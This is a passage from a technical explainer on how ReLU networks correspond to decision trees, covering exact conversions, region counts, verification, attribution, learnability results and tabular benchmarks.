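x2 > 2 and x1 ≤ 5  =  h2 − C − D
x2 ≤ 2 and x1 ≤ 5  =  A − h2 + C + D
```

In fact, every path of all six trees is linearly readable from the encoding's seven units.

The layer-by-layer encoding narrows the choice of tree if we require each node at depth k to be readable from the first k hidden layers. The node "x1 > 8 and x2 > 2" is at depth 2 in three of the six trees. Its indicator equals abc, but the first two layers provide only weighted sums of a, b, c and ab, none of which equals abc. This rules out those three trees. The other three meet the requirement, including the one that starts with x2 > 2, so we cannot tell which question came first, even from a network built level by level from the original tree.

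## Turning any ReLU network into a tree

We can turn any ReLU network into a decision tree, even if it wasn't built from one. The tree checks whether each ReLU is on, one at a time. Once we know which ReLUs are on, the network's output is a linear function of its input (plus a constant), so each leaf of the tree holds one such function.

### One question for each ReLU

An activation pattern records which ReLUs are on (have a positive total) and which are off for a given input. For all inputs with the same pattern, the network only adds and scales linear functions, so its output is also linear.

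Take a network with two inputs, both between 0 and 10, and two ReLUs. The second ReLU receives x2 directly as well as the output of the first:

```
p = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 8)
q = ReLU(2p − x2)
output = 10 + p + q
```

The first ReLU is on when x1 + x2 > 8. If it is off, p is 0 and the total for q is just −x2. If it is on, the total for q is 2(x1 + x2 − 8) − x2, which equals 2·x1 + x2 − 16. The question "is q on?" therefore becomes a different test on each branch:

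| p | q | Condition on the input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x1 + x2 ≤ 8 and x2 ≥ 0 | 10 |
| off | on | x1 + x2 ≤ 8 and x2 < 0 | 10 − x2 |
| on | off | x1 + x2 > 8 and 2·x1 + x2 ≤ 16 | x1 + x2 + 2 |
| on | on | x1 + x2 > 8 and 2·x1 + x2 > 16 | 3·x1 + 2·x2 − 14 |

No input in the square has x2 below 0, so we can drop the second row. Three leaves remain:

```
x1 + x2 > 8 ?
├─ no  → 10
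└─ yes → 2·x1 + x2 > 16 ?
         ├─ no  → x1 + x2 + 2
         └─ yes → 3·x1 + 2·x2 − 14
```

For the input (9, 1), the network computes p = 2, q = 3 and an output of 15. In the tree, both answers are yes, and the leaf gives 27 + 2 − 14 = 15.

The same steps work for any number of ReLUs. Tests for earlier layers have to come first, because their results determine the tests for later layers. With n hidden ReLUs, each path has n tests and the tree has at most 2^n leaves. The splits are usually oblique, since most neurons have non-zero weights on several inputs.

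### The example tree after a round trip

The ramp version of the example tree, with ramps 0.1 wide, has ten ReLUs. Each can be on or off, which allows 1,024 activation patterns, but only 21 of them cover any area of the square from 0 to 10.

The first six questions are whether x1 is above 5, 5.1, 8 and 8.1 and whether x2 is above 2 and 2.1. They cut the square into 15 cells. In 13 of the cells, the other four answers never change. The other two cells, the tiny squares where two ramps overlap, have four patterns each. In the cell near (5, 2), the unit for leaf B is on only if x1 − x2 > 3, which is an oblique split, although the original tree had none.

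Even after we delete every test with only one possible outcome, the new tree has 20 tests and 21 leaves, while the original has three tests and four leaves. Eight of the 21 leaves are constant and together cover 97.7% of the square. Three have the value 10, three have 20, one has 30 and one has 40. The other 13 leaves describe the slopes of the ramps. The new tree matches the network exactly, including the network's errors near the thresholds.

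### What each version proves

Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, proved that what they call locally constant networks are equivalent to oblique decision trees. Such a network runs an ordinary ReLU network, records its activation pattern and looks up the output for that pattern in a table. The output can therefore jump when a unit switches on or off, as a hard tree's output does at a split. The theorem applies to trees with constant leaves and does not cover the ReLU network's own output, which is continuous.

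The proof has two directions. To turn a tree into a locally constant network, Lee and Jaakkola put one neuron for each test in a single hidden layer and store the leaf values in the table. To turn a network into a tree, they rearrange the neurons so that each layer has one, then test them in order. In one of their examples, the first test is x1 − x2 + 1 ≥ 0. The second test is −3·x2 + 8 ≥ 0 if the first is true and −4·x1 + x2 + 4 ≥ 0 if it is false.

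With M neurons, the tree can have 2^M leaves and 2^M − 1 tests. The weights of only M neurons determine all those tests, so the tests can't be chosen independently. A tree with unrelated tests still needs a neuron for each one. Lee and Jaakkola used their networks to train oblique trees by gradient descent, and the networks outperformed competing methods on tasks such as predicting molecular properties.

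*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) made the claim widely known and applies it to the network's own output. It covers fully connected and convolutional networks, with or without skip connections and normalization. For a small network fitted to y = x², removing contradictory branches reduces the tree from 16 leaves to 5. Aytekin also notes that a first layer with 64 units already gives 2^64 branches. The paper extends the claim to any activation function, but a smooth function has no finite set of linear pieces, so a single smooth neuron needs a node with infinitely many branches, which makes the result a tree only in a very loose sense.

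*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (Villani and McBurney, 2023) formally proves that every feedforward ReLU network can be written as a tree with oblique splits and linear leaves that gives the same output on every real-valued input. The paper also derives the linear function for each activation pattern in graph and tensor networks. Networks that multiply the outputs of two layers, as some recurrent networks do, have products of linear functions instead. The theorem gives no practical limit on the size of the tree, and the paper describes finding and storing all the regions as a challenge.

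*Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (Orfanos and Lelis, 2023) turns the idea into an algorithm called RES. It works through the neurons layer by layer and writes each one's total as a formula in the original inputs. It keeps that formula on the neuron's "on" branch and replaces it with 0 on the "off" branch. The proof, by induction over the layers, covers fully connected networks with one linear or logistic output, as well as networks whose layers receive input from all earlier layers. When there are several classes, RES adds tests that compare the output neurons in pairs. A network with n hidden neurons gives a tree of depth n, plus any tests for the class.

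*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) extends the proof to biases, convolutions, pooling, recurrent layers and any activation function made of linear pieces. An activation function with r pieces gives nodes with r branches, and the tree for a recurrent network needs a separate question for each neuron at each time step. The paper's program, RENTT, currently handles only fully connected networks.

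RENTT, from Monke and colleagues, keeps only the branches that at least one data point reaches, so it doesn't have to build the full tree. The tree then reproduces the network on those data, but a new input can have an activation pattern that the tree lacks. RENTT can add the missing branch later if the original network is still available.

### How many leaves occur in practice

The bound of 2^n is often far too high when the network has few inputs. With two inputs, each ReLU in the first layer divides the plane along one straight line. A new line crosses each earlier line at most once, so the 64th line adds at most 64 regions. 64 lines make at most 2,081 regions, and almost all of the 2^64 branches in Aytekin's example would be empty if the network had only two inputs.

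Deeper networks bend these lines, but usually not enough to get near the maximum. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved that the average number of patterns in a network with random starting weights is bounded by the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs, whatever the depth. In their experiments, the number of patterns stayed close to this bound before and during training, even when the networks had to memorize data, a task that should have produced more patterns.

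With 64 neurons and two inputs, the formula gives 4,096 patterns. It is much less helpful with many inputs. For 96 neurons and 54 inputs, it gives about 10^107, far more than the 2^96 possible patterns.

Orfanos and Lelis counted the patterns that trained controllers used in simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged robot walk. Each controller had 32 hidden neurons, so about 4.3 billion patterns were possible. Over 100 episodes, the controllers used only about 190 to 5,000 patterns, depending on the task. These counts cover only the situations the controllers encountered, so the full trees may have many more reachable leaves.

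The trees from RENTT also vary widely in size:

| Task | Inputs | Hidden ReLUs | Nodes RENTT kept | Nodes in the full tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of x | 1 | 12 | 39 | 8,191 |
| y = 4·x1 + x2 + 0.001·x3 | 3 | 12 | 48 | 8,191 |
| Wine Quality | 13 | 12 | 68 | 8,191 |
| California Housing | 8 | 12 | 159 | 8,191 |
| Car Evaluation | 6 | 12 | 398 | 8,191 |
| Forest Cover Type | 54 | 96 | 7,638,684 | about 1.6 × 10^29 |

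The forest network has eight times as many neurons as the car network, and its tree has about 19,000 times as many nodes. A path through 96 questions adds at most 96 nodes, so this tree has at least about 80,000 leaves. The dataset has 581,012 points, so each leaf has at most about seven points on average. A tree that divides its data this finely may well lack the right branch for many new inputs.

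Counting the leaves exactly is usually infeasible for large networks. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that counting the regions where a network is linear is computationally hard. Some existing algorithms start from one region and move from neighbor to neighbor until they have listed every region, which is practical only if there aren't too many.

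### Why the conversion does not explain a network

Being equivalent to a decision tree does not necessarily make a neural network interpretable. Monke and colleagues, who built the equivalent trees, call them "too complex to understand". Villani and McBurney come close to the opposite view when they call such trees "white-box" models that let us fully understand a network's overall behavior.

Nobody can read a tree with seven million nodes, but even small trees can be hard to read because their tests are weighted sums that can include every input. The weights for a neuron in a later layer also depend on which earlier neurons are on, so the same neuron can appear in the tree as thousands of different tests. Understanding one of these tests is little help in understanding the others.

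The conversion also doesn't show what a network has learned. It works for any weights, so a network with random weights has an equivalent tree too. The tree's size is not a reliable sign of learning either, because Hanin and Rolnick's bound was about equally tight before and during training.

The tree also doesn't have to resemble the function that the network was trained on. The linear function in the table needs no tests, and the network fitted it almost perfectly, but RENTT still produced a tree with 48 nodes, which means at least four leaves. The tests come from the network's neurons, whether or not the task needs them, and many other trees can compute the same function.

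Some of these trees are readable, however. Orfanos and Lelis trained a controller with a single hidden neuron to drive an underpowered car out of a valley. Its tree has one test, in which the car's velocity outweighs everything else, so they simplified it by hand to "if the car is moving left, accelerate left; otherwise accelerate right". The simplified rule scored 92.2 on average and the original scored 92.8, both above the 90 that counts as solving the task. But with one neuron and two inputs, the network's formula was already short. For their larger controllers, they assumed that oblique trees are interpretable and did not test whether people understand them.

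### Verifying small controllers

An exact tree can be useful for automated checks even if no person can read it. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, use such trees to check whether a controller will reach its goal from every starting point in a given range. Their networks select the action with the highest score, so the tree first tests which ReLUs are active and then compares the scores, and its leaves hold actions instead of linear functions.

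Before adding a test, the algorithm solves linear programs to check whether inputs can reach both sides of it. If only one side is reachable, it skips the test. Unlike RENTT, the algorithm removes only branches that no input can reach, so the tree agrees with the network on every input. Chang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of inputs, outputs and layers, the tree's size is at most polynomial in the width of the widest hidden layer. But the exponent grows with the number of inputs times the number of layers, so the guarantee is of little use for a network that takes images.

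The paper's smallest example shows why a tree can be easier to verify. The network has one hidden neuron, z = ReLU(x1), and its three actions have the scores 0.001, 0 and z. Describing this network to a solver requires an extra variable for z and a condition that z equals either 0 or x1. The tree uses only x1, choosing action 3 if x1 is above 0.001 and action 1 otherwise. A verifier has to repeat the description for every time step, so the network needs another extra variable for each step.

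Chang and colleagues tested the method on two standard control problems, driving a car up a hill (two inputs) and balancing a pole on a cart (four inputs). They converted every controller in under a minute. Verification with the tree was up to 21 times faster for the car and up to twice as fast for the pole, and the speedup grew with the number of layers. The network still runs the controller, and the tree is used only for the proof.

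Even so, verification remained difficult. When Chang and colleagues checked all the time steps at once, verifying a car controller took longer than their limit of 60,000 seconds beyond 64 steps for a three-leaf tree and beyond 38 steps for the equivalent network. They couldn't verify any pole controller this way beyond 10 steps, so they switched to a method that handles a few steps at a time and may overestimate where the system can go.

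### Exact explanations of single predictions

The linear functions at the leaves can also explain individual predictions. Monke and colleagues define an input's effect as its weight at the leaf, and its contribution as that weight times the input's value. In the two-ReLU network above, the input (9, 1) reaches the leaf 3·x1 + 2·x2 − 14. The effects are 3 and 2, and the contributions are 27 and 2. Adding the constant −14 to the contributions gives the output, 15. This explanation is exact, but it holds only until the input crosses into another leaf.

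SHAP, a widely used explanation method, instead divides the difference between the predictions for an input and a baseline among the features. Villani and McBurney show that if every mixture of the input and the baseline has the same activation pattern, a feature's exact SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its baseline value. The example meets this condition with (8, 2) as the baseline, so the SHAP values are 3·(9 − 8) = 3 and 2·(1 − 2) = −2. They add up to the difference between the outputs, 15 − 14 = 1.

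The second input's importance is therefore 2 by one method and −2 by the other. Both numbers are exact, but they measure different things. This complicates one of RENTT's main results, in which Monke and colleagues treat their own values as the ground truth and report that SHAP and two similar methods differed from those values by more than 150% on real datasets, and by up to about 10,400%. On the simplest test functions, where SHAP and RENTT could be compared most directly, the difference came mainly from the choice of baseline, so the large percentages don't prove that SHAP misdescribes the network.

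These explanations don't require building the whole tree. Running the network once on an input shows which ReLUs are on, which determines the linear function at that input's leaf.

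## What ordinary training produces when the labels come from a tree

An encoding shows that some set of weights reproduces a tree, but training may never reach those weights. Parity, the product of several inputs coded as +1 and −1, is an extreme case. A ReLU network can compute it with a number of units that is only proportional to the number of inputs, yet *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) shows that gradient descent can't learn every parity in a polynomial number of steps. That result concerns the hardest targets, and many trees are much easier to learn. The difficulty depends on whether short ANDs of the tests already help predict the output, so that training can build longer ones from them.

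### Learning long ANDs from short ones

Let s, t and u be the answers to the example tree's three tests, now coded as +1 for yes and −1 for no, so that a = (1 + s)/2 and so on. The theory assumes that the answers are independent coin flips. The tests x1 > 5 and x1 > 8 can't be independent, so the tests here are three separate yes/no inputs in a tree of the same shape. Substituting into 10 + 10a + 10ab + 10abc gives:

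```
18.75 + 8.75s + 3.75t + 1.25u + 3.75st + 1.25su + 1.25tu + 1.25stu
```

Every function of ±1 inputs has exactly one expansion of this kind. Each coefficient is the average of the product of the output and the corresponding term, so it measures how strongly the two are correlated.

*The staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2021) proposed the condition that every term of the expansion with two or more variables must contain another term with exactly one variable fewer. The example tree meets this condition because stu contains st, which contains s.

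Abbe and colleagues proved that a network can learn any function with the staircase property in polynomial time if the function has few terms and no very small or very large coefficients. Each neuron in their network squares a weighted sum of its inputs, which lets it multiply two inputs, because st = (s + t)²/2 − 1. They train one neuron at a time. In the example, a neuron connected to s and a constant learns s, because s correlates with the output. A later neuron that receives this result and t can learn st, and a third can combine st with u. A neuron stays at zero if the product it could compute doesn't correlate with the remaining error.

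The proof uses an unusual network, with sparse random connections and layer-by-layer training, but an experiment with a more standard network gave a similar result. Abbe and colleagues trained a five-layer ReLU network with skip connections and 30 inputs. It learned x1 + x1x2 + … + x1x2⋯x10 almost perfectly, starting with the shorter terms. When the target was only the last term, x1x2⋯x10, the network learned nothing with the same settings.

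A single path indicator always has the staircase property. The AND of k literals is a product of k factors like (1 + s)/2, so its expansion contains all 2^k terms, each with a coefficient of size 1/2^k. Ten literals give 1,024 terms with coefficients of about 0.001. The guarantee is therefore useful only for shallow trees, whose depth grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of inputs.

### Trees with missing steps

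A tree's output is a sum over leaf indicators, and some of their terms can cancel. If a tree tests s and then tests t on both branches, and its leaves hold the XOR of the two answers, every term with one variable cancels. Only st is left, so neither answer alone gives any information about the output.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, studied a looser condition, which requires that the terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one variable not found in earlier terms. They proved that this condition is necessary for learning, and sufficient apart from rare exceptions, in very wide two-layer networks when the number of training examples is proportional to the number of input variables.

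The function x1 + x1x2x3 shows why a missing step stops training. The weight on x2 can grow only if the weight on x3 is non-zero, and vice versa. In the limit of many inputs, both start at zero, so neither grows.

The exceptions are symmetric functions, including the simple tree "if s then t else u". With ±1 outputs, its expansion is ½(t + u + st − su), which meets both conditions. But swapping t and u while reversing s leaves the function unchanged, so the weight on s must equal its own negative and stays at zero. The textbook network described earlier did learn this function because, with only three inputs, its random starting weights were large enough to break the symmetry. Even without the symmetry, the root's variable, s, has no term of its own in the expansion, so a network must first learn something about the tests below the root.

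How much longer does training take when a step is missing? Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, define a function's leap as the largest number of new variables that any term adds, in the best possible order. They conjecture that a function of a few variables with leap k takes about d^(k−1) training steps for d inputs, or about d steps if k is 1. The steps column below ignores constants and logarithms:

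| Tree | Terms (besides the constant) | Leap | Steps for 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example tree's shape | s, t, u, st, su, tu, stu | 1 | 100 |
| If s then t else u (unequal leaf values) | t, u, st, su | 1 | 100 |
| XOR of s and t | st | 2 | 100 |
| If s then XOR of t and u, else 0 | tu, stu | 2 | 100 |
| Parity of three inputs | stu | 3 | 10,000 |
| Parity of four inputs | stuv | 4 | 1,000,000 |

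Parity inside a tree is therefore a minor obstacle when it is a small XOR and a serious one when it involves more variables. Abbe and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for some functions of normally distributed inputs, using two-layer networks and a modified training procedure. In an experiment with 100 inputs, they trained a network on a function whose successive terms bring in 1, 4, 4 and 5 new variables. The error fell in stages, with long plateaus between them.

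Exact cancellation also depends on the inputs being fair coin flips. If s and t are each "yes" 60% of the time, their averages are 0.2. Writing s = 0.2 + s′ and t = 0.2 + t′ turns their XOR into 0.04 + 0.2s′ + 0.2t′ + s′t′, which has one-variable terms again. Abbe and colleagues (2021) note that if every input has its own random bias, a shallow tree is very likely to be close to a function with the staircase property. They expected their learning theorem to extend to biased inputs but did not prove it.

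Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, study functions in which each new term is a product of several earlier ones, so x1x2 and x3x4 lead directly to x1x2x3x4. They prove that deep networks can learn such functions efficiently, again with layer-by-layer training, and that networks of fixed depth with smooth activations can't approximate some of them. This matters little for shallow trees, because no term can have more variables than the tree has levels.

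### Greedy tree learners need almost the same staircase

CART, the standard method for fitting a tree, is greedy. At each node, it chooses the split that best predicts the output by itself. If the output is the XOR of two of d inputs, no single split improves the prediction, so CART picks more or less at random. In *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024) proved that CART and random forests need a number of examples exponential in d when the function lacks the merged-staircase property. When a function of m variables has this property, CART needs only about 2^m·log d examples, barring rare coincidences among the coefficients.

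Greedy trees and networks therefore learn nearly the same functions easily. Trees need fewer examples when the staircase is complete, since log d grows much more slowly than d. If a step is missing, networks need a number of examples polynomial in d, while trees need exponentially many. This advantage is proved for parities, and for other functions it depends on the conjecture about leaps.

### A network whose tests are easy to compare with a tree's

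These results are about accuracy, which doesn't show whether the trained network contains the tree's tests. Banerjee, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Networks Learn Features from Local Discontinuities in the Label Function*, looked for those tests directly. They replaced the ReLU network with a deep linearly gated network, which has two parts. The first part has no activation functions, so each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of the original inputs, however deep the neuron is. The sign of this sum opens or closes a gate, so every gate is an oblique split. In the second part, a fixed signal passes through layers of weights, and each gate switches one neuron on or off. The output is:

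```
output = sum over gate paths of
         (path value × gate in layer 1 × … × gate in last layer)
```

A gate path consists of one neuron from each layer, and its value is the product of the weights along it. A product of gates is an AND of tests, so the sum over gate paths resembles the sum over a tree's leaves, except that many gate paths can be open at once. Banerjee and colleagues replace the hard gates with sigmoids to make training possible.

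A gate's boundary is a hyperplane, unlike the bent boundaries in the later layers of a ReLU network, so we can measure its distance from a split in the tree.

The labels came from an oblique tree of depth 4 with 15 splits. The inputs were 30,000 random points on a sphere in 100 dimensions. All the splits were perpendicular to one another and passed through the sphere's center, and each pair of sibling leaves had opposite labels. The network had four layers of 20 gates each, which makes 80 gates and 160,000 gate paths.

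Banerjee and colleagues measured the distance between a gate and a split as the distance between their unit weight vectors, ignoring sign. It is 0 if the two hyperplanes coincide and about 1.41 if they are perpendicular. The distance from each split to its nearest gate fell from between 1.17 and 1.28 before training to between 0.05 and 0.10 afterward, an angle of about 3 to 6 degrees.

The gates were not spread evenly over the splits. The second column below gives the chance that crossing a split changes the label, which follows from the tree's design:

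| Depth of split | Chance that crossing it changes the label | Gates within 0.3 of each split | Distance to nearest gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (root) | 50% | 13 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 25% | 3 and 5 | 0.06–0.07 |
| 2 | 12.5% | 1 or 2 | 0.05–0.10 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 1 or 2 | 0.06–0.09 |

This pattern fits Banerjee and colleagues' conjecture that jumps in the label attract the network's own boundaries, and that jumps with a wider reach attract more of them. The table describes one typical run.

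Of the 80 gates, 36 ended up within 0.3 of a split, and the other 44 matched none. Someone who already knew which gates to pick could use them to build a tree that is about 95% accurate. Without the true tree for comparison, it would be hard to tell the useful gates from the rest.

More gates did not help. In a network with 400 gates, 27 were near the root, but four of the 15 splits had no gate within 0.3. Banerjee and colleagues attribute this to the greediness of gradient descent, which moves many gates to the same split and leaves other splits with none nearby.

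### Extracting the tree

Because many gates lie near the root's split, Banerjee and colleagues can find the root without knowing the tree. They cluster the gates' hyperplanes and use the center of the largest cluster as the root's split. They then divide the training data at this split, train a new gated network on each part, and repeat until a group has only one label or too few points. A full tree of depth 4 takes 15 networks.

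So only the root comes from the network trained on all the data. The method copies weights directly into the tree, but it needs training data and doesn't read a whole tree from one trained network.

Banerjee and colleagues compared the extracted trees with other methods on three datasets of this kind:

| Test accuracy | 20 inputs | 100 inputs | 500 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated network | 96.1% | 94.3% | 65.1% |
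| Extracted tree | 93.1% | 88.2% | 62.5% |
| ReLU network | 90.6% | 82.3% | 62.1% |
| Best other oblique tree learner | 84.9% | 64.7% | 61.3% |
| Linear classifier | 63.4% | 61.9% | 60.7% |
| Random forest | 65.9% | 58.8% | 54.6% |
| CART | 57.3% | 54.5% | 51.5% |

Only the seven upper splits have equal numbers of positive and negative labels on each side. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the failure of greedy methods to every split having this property, but each of the eight bottom splits determines the label for one-eighth of the points, so by itself it predicts the label correctly 56% of the time. The best weighted sum of the eight is right about 61.5% of the time, close to the linear classifier's results. With 500 inputs, even the gated network barely beat 61.5%, so none of the methods learned much about how the splits combine.

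CART had a second handicap, since it can use only axis-aligned splits and these trees were oblique. The gated network had an advantage because its gates were hyperplanes through the center, like the tree's splits, and its output was a sum of ANDs.

### What carries over to ReLU networks

With 100 inputs, the ReLU network was right 82.3% of the time. No linear classifier could come close to that, so the network must have learned something about how the tests interact. Because its accuracy was sensitive to the training settings, better tuning might narrow the gap with the gated network.

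Banerjee and colleagues did not measure whether the ReLU network's boundaries moved toward the tree's splits. They believe the same principle applies, but acknowledge that bent boundaries rule out the simple comparison they used for gates. The first layer of a ReLU network does have straight boundaries, so one could measure it the same way and use linear probes for later layers.

The layer in which a test appears may also depend on the architecture. In an example with two inputs, the gates in the first layer hardly moved during training, while those in later layers moved toward the splits. When Banerjee and colleagues gave every gate its own weights on the inputs, instead of computing its weighted sum from the previous layer, the gates in the first layer moved too. Finding no splits in one layer of a trained network is therefore weak evidence that the network has not learned them.

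### No preference for the original axes

Most trees in practice have axis-aligned splits, such as x1 > 5. Ordinary training has no built-in bias toward these over splits such as 0.6·x1 + 0.8·x2 > 4, so any bias has to come from the data. Suppose we rotate all the inputs and apply the same rotation to each first-layer weight vector. The first layer's weighted sums stay the same, so the network makes the same predictions. The gradient for each first-layer weight vector is a weighted sum of input vectors, so it rotates too, and the two networks still match after each training step. If the random starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction, gradient descent therefore learns a rotated tree just as well as the original.

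A learner like CART, by contrast, considers only splits along the original axes. This is a large advantage when the true splits are axis-aligned, and it explains why Tan and colleagues find that CART needs so few examples. Increasing the number of inputs, d, from 100 to 10,000 multiplies d by 100 but only doubles log d. But if the true splits are oblique, a short path of axis-aligned splits can't approximate a weighted sum of many inputs.

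In experiments by Banerjee and colleagues, the ReLU network beat the random forest by more than 23 percentage points on the oblique trees with 100 inputs. But the random forest was more accurate on 16 of 20 real tabular datasets, while the ReLU network was more accurate on three and they tied on one.

Some training methods treat the coordinate axes differently from other directions. Sign-based gradient descent changes every weight by the same amount, and Adam, a widely used optimizer, adjusts each weight on its own scale. With either method, rotating the data does not rotate the updates in the same way.

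### Smooth functions first

Networks also tend to learn smooth patterns before sharp ones. Abbe and colleagues cite two earlier papers showing that two-layer ReLU networks learn the low-frequency parts of a function faster than the high-frequency parts. A tree's jumps contain both. A function that switches between −1 and +1 at regular intervals, for example, is a sum of waves:

```
(4/π) × (sin x + sin(3x)/3 + sin(5x)/5 + …)
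```

The first wave accounts for 81% of the variance and already has the right sign everywhere except at the jumps. A network could therefore classify almost every point correctly while its output rises and falls gently. The flat regions and sharp edges of a tree depend on the later waves, which training fits more slowly. Penalizing large weights also discourages sharp edges, because a network with one hidden layer would need an infinite weight norm to represent a hard tree.

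### Networks and tree ensembles on tabular data

These two tendencies seem to put networks at a disadvantage on tabular data, where the columns often have separate meanings and the output can change abruptly. In 2022, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux published "Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?" The title was a reasonable summary of the evidence at the time, but the comparison has since changed.

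*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51. Only 12 of the 47 datasets that Grinsztajn and colleagues used met its criteria. After it tuned each method and combined several versions of each, the best conventional networks matched or beat gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees. On smaller datasets, the best results came from tabular foundation models, which are networks already trained on many other tables. These models take a new training table as part of their input and predict from it without changing their weights, so their success is weak evidence of what gradient descent would learn from that table alone.

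Foundation models improved further in 2026. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report by the model's developers, one version beat every model outside the TabPFN family, including tuned tree ensembles, by more than 200 rating points on TabArena. A 200-point lead means an expected win rate of about 76%. In September, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reported that foundation models or automated systems that select and combine models held all top ten places. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost, the strongest boosted-tree method, on 13 of 14 datasets for predicting loan defaults and on 6 of 7 for predicting the size of losses.

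Boosted trees still do better on some datasets. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compared TabPFN-3 with XGBoost, another boosted-tree method, on medical data. TabPFN-3 scored higher on diabetes, heart disease and breast cancer. XGBoost scored higher on two collections of intensive-care records, MIMIC (0.819 against 0.792) and eICU (0.792 against 0.759).

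## Reading a tree directly from the weights

Someone with access to a network's weights can search them for a decision tree, whose presence accuracy scores can't establish. In an unmodified two-layer encoding, the search takes only a few steps.

### Rebuilding the example tree

Each row of first-layer weights gives one test. If a unit has a single non-zero weight w and a bias β, it switches at −β/w, the formula that Richmond and colleagues use to turn a network's tests back into thresholds. The rows below come from the example network after some rescaling, which doesn't affect what threshold units output:

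| Unit | Weight on x1 | Weight on x2 | Bias | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 4 | 0 | −20 | x1 > 20/4 = 5 |
| h2 | 0 | 3 | −6 | x2 > 6/3 = 2 |
| h3 | 2 | 0 | −16 | x1 > 16/2 = 8 |

A negative weight reverses the inequality, so a weight of −4 and a bias of 20 would mean x1 < 5. A row with several non-zero weights encodes an oblique split.

The second-layer weights then give the order of the tests. As before, the root is the test with a non-zero weight in every leaf unit, and the same rule finds the next test on each side of it. In the example, this gives h1, then h2, then h3. The output weights give the leaf values, so the result is the original tree.

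If every internal node has its own test unit, each step has exactly one candidate, because a test on one side of a split never appears on the other side. If several nodes share a unit, a step may have two candidates, and either one leads to a correct tree.

Reading a unit requires its bias as well as the signs of its weights, because the bias determines whether the unit computes an AND. With a bias of 0.5 instead of −0.5, unit B would fire for "h1 or not h2". For weights of ±1, a unit with p positive weights computes an AND if its bias is above −p and at most 1 − p.

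The procedure also fails if someone has deleted redundant literals, as Banerjee does before converting a tree. Leaf D's unit would then have no weight on h1, and no test would have a non-zero weight in every leaf unit. We can restore the missing weight from the thresholds, since x1 > 8 implies x1 > 5.

### How much change a leaf unit tolerates

Further training disturbs these tidy numbers. Suppose the test units still output exactly 0 or 1, but a leaf unit's bias changes by δ0 and its weights change by δ1 to δn. The unit's total then changes by

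```
δ0 + δ1·h1 + δ2·h2 + … + δn·hn
```

Each h is 0 or 1, so the size of this change is at most the sum of the absolute values of all the δs. Before the change, the total was 0.5 for inputs that belong to the leaf and −0.5 or lower for all others. The unit's output therefore stays correct for every input as long as

```
|δ0| + |δ1| + |δ2| + … + |δn| < 0.5
```

Leaf D has three weights and a bias, so each of these four numbers can change by any amount less than 0.125. If all four fall by exactly 0.125, the total for an input in leaf D drops from 0.5 to 0 and the unit switches off.

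In a complete tree of depth 10, a leaf unit has ten non-zero weights and a bias, and each can change by about 0.045 if the zero weights stay fixed. If training can also change the zero weights, 1,023 weights and the bias can change, and the limit for each falls to about 0.0005. This is the worst-case limit, since changes with different signs partly cancel.

Inexact test outputs also reduce the same margin. Coding the answers as −1 and +1, as Richmond and colleagues do, helps somewhat. They choose the bias so that, with weights of 1, the total is 1 at the correct leaf and at most −1 elsewhere, which doubles the limit to 1.

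The test units tolerate changes better, because a unit whose threshold has moved can still be read as a threshold test. New weights on other inputs are a problem, though, because they tilt the split. If h1 becomes 4·x1 + 0.1·x2 − 20, its boundary runs from x1 = 5 at the bottom of the square to x1 = 4.75 at the top. Ignoring the small weight gives back the test x1 > 5, which sends 1.25% of the square down the wrong branch.

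### Training a network that starts as a tree

In 1994, Banerjee gave the connections along a tree's paths weights of 5 and added weak connections of +0.025 or −0.025 everywhere else for training to build on. The weak connections have almost no effect at first. The trees had fewer than 25 nodes, so the weak connections into a leaf unit add up to at most 0.6, well below the margin of 2.5 that the weights of 5 give it.

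After training with back-propagation, the average error rates over 15 runs were:

| Dataset | Decision tree | Network with the same layout, random start | Network started from the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 8.5% | 4.56% | 3.88% |
| Thyroid | 8.2% | 4.37% | 3.68% |
| Glass | 28.3% | 29.94% | 27.57% |

These figures overstate how well all the networks perform, because Banerjee reported each one at the number of epochs where it did best. On the thyroid data the error fell by more than half, so training must have changed the function considerably. Banerjee did not check whether the thresholds had moved or the weak connections had grown, so we don't know if the tree could still be read from the weights.

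Biau and colleagues compared two ways of training a converted forest of 30 trees, each at most six levels deep. In the sparse version, only the tree's own connections could change, while in the fully connected version, weights that started at zero could change too. On a concrete-strength dataset, training all the trees jointly reduced the forest's error from 8.39 to 7.78 with sparse connections and to 6.44 with full ones. On protein data, both versions reduced it from 5.06 to 4.77, so keeping only the tree's connections does not always make the network less accurate.

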